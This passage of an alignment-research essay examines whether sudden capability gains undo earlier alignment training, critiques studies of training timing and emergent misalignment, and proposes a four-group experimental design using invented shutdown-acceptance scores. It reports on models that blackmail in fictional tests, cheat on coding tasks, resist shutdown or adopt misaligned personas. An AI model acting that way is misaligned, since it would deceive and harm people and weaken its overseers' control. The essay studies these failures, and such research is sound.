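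One check would be to compare models at equal prediction error instead of equal amounts of training. If the penalized models fall on the same curve as the normal one, the penalty probably only slowed their learning. If they score higher at the same error, the missing heads are a better explanation.

A more basic problem is that each condition appears to be a single run, as Aoyama and Wilcox describe no repeated seeds. On Dundee, all five final scores were between roughly 0.048 and 0.050, and single runs can't show whether a difference that small exceeds the variation between seeds. The follow-up paper uses repeated seeds for transition times but not for the match to reading times. Researchers could estimate this variation without new training by using the ten public PolyPythias runs at each model size.

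Each run took about 70 hours on one graphics processor. Seven seeds for each of the five conditions would take about 2,450 hours on one processor, or about 13 days on eight.

The small models also seem to have been trained on the same text repeatedly. Their training sample contained 1 billion tokens, so training on 10 billion tokens would take about ten passes. Repetition can't explain a peak at 64 million tokens, but it may have contributed to the later decline by encouraging memorization. If it did, a penalty that made memorization harder would raise the score for a reason unrelated to the transition.

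Even a clear gain from suppression would not show that the harm came through later learning, because a suppressed model lacks both the heads and whatever they would have led it to learn. Aoyama and Wilcox favour later learning largely because removing heads gave no clear result, but that experiment was too weak to exclude a direct effect. They also cite work by Kuribayashi and colleagues, who improved the match to reading times by shortening the text that a trained model could see. At least part of the harm therefore seems to come from how a trained model uses context. It may have learned this use during the transition or long after it.

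The study provides good evidence against a fixed token count and suggestive evidence that grammatical attention contributes to the decline. It doesn't establish that the transition as a whole causes the decline.

### What a version with an alignment score would need

The study first needs a behaviour that small models can show and that the new capability could plausibly disturb. For induction heads, researchers could train a model from the start on text in which a certain kind of request always gets a refusal, then test whether it still refuses when the prompt contains several examples of compliance. A model that has learned to continue patterns in its prompt may comply. A model that can't yet use its prompt might keep refusing only because it lacks that ability, so the researchers should also measure refusals without the examples.

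Researchers would also need a way to prevent the transition without changing the batch size or penalizing attention. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and sequence length fixed but selected training text so that only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated word pair, and induction heads did not form. Researchers could then check whether refusals hold up equally well with this method and with an attention penalty.

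The study would also need tests for both kinds of head in every run, sham penalties, seven or eight matched pairs and denser checkpoints around the transition. Researchers should remove heads from trained models in groups as well as one at a time.

### The closest studies of alignment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied this set of controls to an alignment score across a capability transition. Some studies of emergent misalignment use individual controls well, but their models don't go through a clear capability jump. Rao and colleagues could not find an internal transition that consistently predicted when misalignment began.

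Domingues and colleagues have the best matched runs. They paired each model fine-tuned on harmful answers with a control that had the same seed and settings and differed only in its training answers. On behaviours they scored against a reference, the misalignment measure rose by an average of 0.261 in the models trained on harmful answers and fell by 0.023 in the controls. The two groups' capability scores differed by only 1.5 percentage points, so lost capability is unlikely to explain the gap.

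Jose and Stastny treated the run as the unit of analysis, reducing each run to a single score, with four or five runs per condition. They compared models that had learned to cheat after fine-tuning on synthetic documents with models that had learned to do so under instructions in the prompt. The difference had a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible in their test with so few runs. The p-value rose to between 0.016 and 0.024 when they left out one of the evaluations.

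For suppression, the nearest example is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which reports blocking an internal direction associated with a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. After two passes through the data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the block. However, the blocked direction represents a disposition rather than a capability. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned was less effective, either because the misalignment didn't depend only on that direction or because removal was a weaker intervention. Either explanation could also apply to Aoyama and Wilcox's experiments, in which suppressing heads during training had clearer effects than removing them afterwards.

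## Changing when alignment training happens

Developers have to decide when to give a model its alignment training. Aligning a model before a capability jump works only if the effects survive the jump. To test whether they do, researchers can give some runs alignment training before the transition and other runs the same training after it. In each group, they let half of the runs make the transition and prevent it in the rest, so they can measure whether the transition changes a model's alignment score.

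Suppose the invented model's average scores for accepting shutdown, at the end of training, are:

| Alignment training | With the transition | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 85 | −25 |
| Late | 88 | 90 | −2 |

The transition costs 25 points when alignment training comes before it and 2 points when alignment training comes afterwards. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction:

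(60 − 85) − (88 − 90) = −23

The 23-point interaction is the extra damage that the transition does when alignment training is already in place. The 5 points between 85 and 90 are ordinary forgetting, since neither of those groups made the transition and the early group had longer to lose what it had learned. A researcher who let every run make the transition would see only 60 and 88, and could not tell that 5 points of that 28-point gap are forgetting and 23 are the interaction.

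Comparing against the late runs also cancels out any side effect of suppression that is the same size for early and late training. Suppose the method that prevents the transition raises shutdown acceptance by 6 points on its own. The true scores without the transition would then be 79 and 84, and the interaction would still be (60 − 79) − (88 − 84) = −23.

### Setting up the four groups

All four groups can start from one checkpoint. Suppose the model learns to plan at step 41,000 and the mechanism starts to form at around step 36,000. From step 30,000, the early runs get 2,000 steps of alignment training while the late runs get 2,000 steps of neutral text. At step 50,000, the early runs get the neutral text and the late runs get the alignment training, so by step 52,000 all runs have seen the same data, but the early and late runs have seen it in different orders. In half of the early runs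 and half of the late runs, the researcher prevents the transition, starting at step 32,000 and continuing until the last test.

The researcher should also check that the early and late runs learn to plan at about the same step. Alignment training could make planning appear sooner, for example if its documents describe AI systems making plans, or delay it by changing how the model learns.

An interaction takes more runs to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four groups. With independent runs, the number needed in each group is

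n = 4 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where δ is now the size of the interaction. With σ at 10 points, as before, detecting an interaction of 23 points takes about six runs per group, or 24 in total. Detecting one of 8 points takes 49 per group, or 196 in total, compared with about 50 runs for a simple difference of that size. Forking helps a great deal. If the four runs that share a checkpoint have scores that correlate at 0.8, about twelve sets of four are enough to detect 8 points.

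### What each pattern of results would mean

The four scores can form several patterns:

| Early, with transition | Early, without | Late, with transition | Late, without | Interaction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 88 | 90 | −23 | The transition undoes earlier alignment training |
| 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 0 | Models forget, but the transition does no harm |
| 60 | 85 | 65 | 90 | 0 | The transition does the same harm whenever the training happens |
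| 85 | 85 | 65 | 90 | +25 | The transition makes models harder to align afterwards |
| 85 | 85 | 90 | 75 | −15 | The transition helps models learn from later alignment training |

Scores of 60, 85, 88 and 90 would be evidence against aligning a model before the jump and relying on it to stay aligned. An interaction of +25 would support that plan, because the model would be harder to align after the jump. If the jump did the same harm whether alignment training came before or after it, changing the timing would not help, and developers would need a different kind of training.

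The interaction alone can mislead because it is negative both when the transition undoes earlier training (−23) and when it only makes later training more effective (−15). In the second case the early-trained models lost nothing, so researchers should always report all four scores.

Two more groups, with no alignment training, would show how much early alignment training still contributes after the transition. Suppose these runs score 40 with the transition and 65 without it. Early alignment training then adds 20 points in both cases (60 − 40 and 85 − 65), so the transition did not reduce its effect. The 25-point fall came from a change that also affects models without alignment training. If these runs instead score 50 in both cases, the contribution of early alignment training fell from 35 points to 10, so the transition undid most of it.

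Results near 100% need care because the size and even the sign of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. If early training scores 60% with the transition and 80% without, and late training scores 88% and 96%, the interaction is −12 percentage points. In log-odds it is about +0.2, which would suggest that the transition did slightly more harm to late training. In the main example, the interaction is negative on both scales, at about −1.1 in log-odds.

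### An earlier start often means more data

Most published studies of timing introduce safety or alignment data at different points in training and then keep using it until the end, so an earlier start also means training on more of it.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced to models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful text with a warning tag. One model trained from the start on a mixture that included this data. Two others began with safe text only and switched to the mixture, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. A fourth saw only safe text throughout. The researchers also repeated the comparison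 without the warning tags.

Under ordinary text generation, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the least likely to complete harmful prompts, and the one that saw only safe text was the most likely. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that switched after 20% did best. The ranking changed with SafeBeam, a search method that discards possible answers if the model predicts that the warning tag will come next. Including the safety data from the start then worked best, except against strings of text optimized to make a model comply, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better.

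The three starting points gave the models 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of the mixture, so quantity varied along with timing. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which they take as a sign that timing matters beyond quantity. Their results do rule out that more is always better. But if a moderate amount of safety data works best, starting at 20% or 60% would look best even if timing had no effect of its own. Training a model on a smaller amount spread over all of training would help separate the two explanations.

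Chance may also explain some of the differences. The graphs show a standard deviation over five seeds, but these seem to be seeds for generating answers rather than training models. The appendix describes averaging over five samples. The SafeBeam results, which involve no random sampling, have no spread, although five separately trained models would have differed there too. One caption mentions five training runs, but that graph's method uses five seeds to refit a small classifier to a model's internal activity. Each pretraining run took six or seven days on 32 GPUs, and there is no sign that Sam and colleagues repeated any.

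*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) has a similar problem with dose. It compares models trained on comments about safety only in post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) with models trained on them in pretraining too. The models trained on them in both stages kept their safe behaviour longer under harmful fine-tuning, but they also appear to have had more safety data.

### Giving every run the same dose

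A study can isolate the effect of timing by holding the total amount of alignment data constant and changing only when the model sees it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, did this with text about music. Their 135-million-parameter models saw the music data exactly once, part of it mixed into pretraining and the rest in a separate stage afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on chemistry. The more music text they moved into pretraining, the worse the models predicted music text before the chemistry training and the better they predicted it afterwards. Whether early or late training looked better therefore depended on when the models were tested.

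*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared equal doses of alignment training given at different times. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging their content against a written set of principles. One model with 3 billion weights learned from these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another learned from the same comments only in the final stage of pretraining. This second model also processed the documents again as context for the comments, without learning from them again, so it processed somewhat more text. Both models then had identical post-training.

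In a test of moral dilemmas, the model that had the comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The difference was only about 4 points between models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The late models did as well or slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Minder and colleagues used one seed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but dose can't explain the 19-point difference.

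Early and late alignment training may differ in strength even with the same number of tokens, because a document changes the weights less when the learning rate is lower, as it usually is late in training. Using the same learning rate in both periods avoids this. The share of alignment data in each batch should also be the same, since a model may respond differently to alignment documents that are concentrated together than to ones scattered among other text.

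The best time to introduce data can also depend on how often it is repeated. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) mixed music data into the pretraining of one-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned them on the same data. Mixing the music in from the start helped consistently when they had 300 million tokens of it. When they had only 30 million, adding it only in the last 20 billion of 200 billion pretraining tokens worked better than any mixture they tried from the start. One of those early mixtures contained the same total amount of music as the late one, about 200 million tokens, or between six and seven passes through the data. The best time to introduce one set of alignment documents may therefore be wrong for a smaller set, even if the total number of alignment tokens in training is the same.

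### Late training is more recent at the time of the test

A model's latest training tends to strongly influence its behaviour. If researchers test every model at the end of a run, late alignment training has an advantage that may be unrelated to the transition.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found large effects of recent data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on general text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one set of documents the systems behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly. The models saw the documents throughout base training (all training before post-training), in roughly the last 9% of it, or in an added stage that made up the last 1%. On questions about similar situations, the models chose the misaligned of two options this often:

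| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of documents | Good AI, base model | Good AI, after post-training | Bad AI, base model | Bad AI, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Last 9% | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Last 1% | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

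In the base models, later documents had larger effects in both directions, even with only about a tenth as much data. The two late versions are the fairest comparison because they used the same amount of data. But documents about AI made up half of the text in the last 1% of training and only about 1% in the stage before. The last stage also restarted the learning rate. The larger effect could therefore come from the documents' recency, their concentration or the learning rate.

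The order changed after post-training. Documents about good behaviour now worked best when the model had seen them throughout, and almost as well when it had seen them in the last 1%. Tice and colleagues also trained models on data with most other text about AI removed. After post-training, those models chose the misaligned option least often with documents in the last 1% (11.9%), compared with 15.6% with documents throughout and 20.4% with documents in the last 9%. Each condition had only one run, which took about 20,000 processor-hours, so small differences like these could be due to chance. The published error bars show variation between eight ways of presenting the questions, not between runs.

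The effect of recent data can also stay hidden until further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, forked six runs from one partly trained checkpoint and changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the six models scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. But they behaved very differently after identical further training. Safety text protected a model during this later training only if it came in the final 500 million tokens, not earlier in pretraining.

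Researchers can correct for recency by testing each model after the same delay. In the schedule above, early alignment training ends at step 32,000 and late alignment training at step 52,000, so a delay of 20,000 steps puts the tests at steps 52,000 and 72,000. When tested, the late-trained models have had 20,000 more steps of training in total than the early-trained models, and they are 31,000 steps past the transition, compared with 11,000 for the early-trained models. If the transition always occurs at the same step, no schedule can make the delay, the total training and the time since the transition all equal. The comparison runs reduce this problem, because each group has its own runs without the transition, which the researcher tests at the same step. Testing at several delays would still help show whether the interaction persists.

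Alternatively, researchers can change when the transition happens and keep the timing of alignment training fixed. Every run might get alignment training at step 40,000, with the transition at step 30,000 in some runs and step 50,000 in others. All runs then get the same amount of alignment training, at the same step and with the same delay before testing. Reweighting the data or lifting a penalty partway through training can move some transitions, although in BERT lifting the penalty at the wrong moment damaged the model. Comparing seeds that make the transition at different steps takes less compute, but those seeds may also differ in how easily they forget.

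### A less capable model may learn less

In experiments by Sam and colleagues, starting alignment training later sometimes worked better. They suggest that a model may not be ready to benefit from this training before the transition. A model that has already learned about language and the world may connect safety data to what it knows, whereas a weaker model may pick up only shallow rules. They did not test this explanation.

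In the main example, the 5-point gap between the groups without the transition could come from lack of readiness rather than forgetting. Suppose the early-trained models scored 86 right after their alignment training and ended at 85, while the late-trained models scored 91 and ended at 90. Both groups would have forgotten only 1 point, and the early group would have ended lower because it learned less from its alignment training.

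The researcher needs to test each model immediately after its alignment training to measure how much it learned. For the early runs, this test must come before the planning mechanism starts to form. If the early group has learned less, the researcher can report how much each group lost after that first test, or train the early group for longer until both groups reach the same score. With longer training, the groups no longer receive equal amounts of alignment training, so it is best to run both versions and check whether the results agree.

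The test should cover knowledge as well as behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave and why. They then tested whether the models could recall the constitution, how they answered open-ended questions about values, and whether they would blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to do better on the other two tests. But later reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good responses, improved recall without improving the answers to open-ended questions. A model that can recall its principles before a transition may therefore still not have learned to act on them.

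Early and late training may not last equally well, even if models score the same on the first test. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on music until it stopped improving. Models that had also seen music in pretraining were no better at that point, but they forgot less during the chemistry training that followed. The six models that Lu and colleagues compared also differed little until later training. The early runs without the transition are therefore needed to show how well early alignment training lasts when the model keeps training but gains no new capability.

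Minder and colleagues' better model, which had a 19-point advantage, got its first comments before it could understand any text. But the comments continued throughout pretraining, so most of them came after the model had learned to read, and the advantage doesn't show that readiness is unimportant. In the earliest versions from the other two studies, Sam's safety mixture and Tice's documents also continued to the end of base training. To test whether alignment training survives a transition, researchers need early training that stops before the transition begins.

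### Alignment training followed by other training

Some studies stop alignment training and then train the model on something else. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. On one jailbreak test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the share back to about 2%. The models' choices in moral dilemmas also got worse, though the models that had the comments from the start still did better than the others. A study could easily attribute damage like this to a capability jump if it had no runs without the transition.

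OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test with much stronger models. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding but no safety training. Afterwards, their scores on science and programming tests did not differ significantly.

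The documents still had a clear effect on multiple-choice questions like those in Tice's study. The copy that had read about good behaviour did best, and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook that had not served as a source for the documents. In more realistic tests they mostly disappeared:

- In conversations, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one of these, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being. The copy trained on good behaviour was less willing to blackmail someone.
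- When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, the three copies had similar average scores.

In the conversation tests, both copies trained on alignment documents did at least as well as the third copy, which skipped that stage. OpenAI suggests that training on discussion of alignment in any form may have made the topic more prominent to the model. The extra training might also have helped regardless of its subject. A fourth copy, trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, could have tested that.

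These results are discouraging for relying on early alignment training, but they don't show that reasoning training erased its effects. The realistic tests were also much less like the documents, so the early training may never have influenced behaviour on them. When the researchers tracked alignment during reinforcement learning, scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell slightly in two copies, and rose and then fell in the copy trained on bad behaviour. On most of the conversation tests, alignment improved as training continued. Researchers would have to compare the copies on the realistic tests before the reasoning training to tell whether an effect disappeared or never existed.

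Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether alignment training persists, with a more positive result. They prepared four versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave one only general fine-tuning, and trained the other three on documents about the constitution before fine-tuning each in a different way. All four then went through reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that began more aligned stayed more aligned than the others throughout. Kutasov and colleagues add that the earlier training and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

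However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and the researchers chose it because it seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. The result shows that the benefits of early alignment training can persist through more alignment training, but not that they would survive a large gain in capability. The difference from OpenAI's result could come from the type of reinforcement learning, but the two companies also used different models, documents and tests.

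### Why none of these studies isolates a transition

Sam, Tice and Minder varied when alignment data was introduced during training. None of them looked for a sudden capability gain between those points or trained runs in which the gain did not happen. In terms of the main example, they could compare 60 with 88 but could not find the 85 or the 90. Any difference they found could come from forgetting, recency or anything else the model learned between the two points.

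OpenAI varied the content of the documents and kept the date the same. Its reasoning training presumably made all three copies much more capable, which is closer to what the sharp left turn describes. But every copy went through that training, and the published results don't identify a sudden gain during it. A suitable comparison would need the same amount of reinforcement learning without the improvement in reasoning, and it is unclear how researchers could achieve that. Random rewards, for example, would prevent much of the learning but might also change the model's behaviour in other ways.

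Changing the stage of training is a poor substitute for controlling whether a transition occurs, because several things usually change at once. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model that had read about bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of the next stage. The share of documents about bad behaviour stayed the same, but the new stage raised the learning rate again, lengthened the text the model saw at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and added multiple-choice questions, the format of the alignment test. Tice and colleagues could not explain the improvement. If the model had also gained a new capability at that point, that capability would have looked like the cause.

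The two-by-two design needs a transition that comes late enough for the model to learn something from alignment training first. Induction heads are otherwise the easiest transition to prevent, but they are a difficult choice because they form when a model can still do very little. Zhao's partly reset copies of Qwen2.5 may be a better starting point, because they keep most of what the original model learned and only some of them acquire the exam skill. Researchers could teach these copies to refuse a certain kind of request either before or after the exam training, and check that the copies had learned to refuse before going further.
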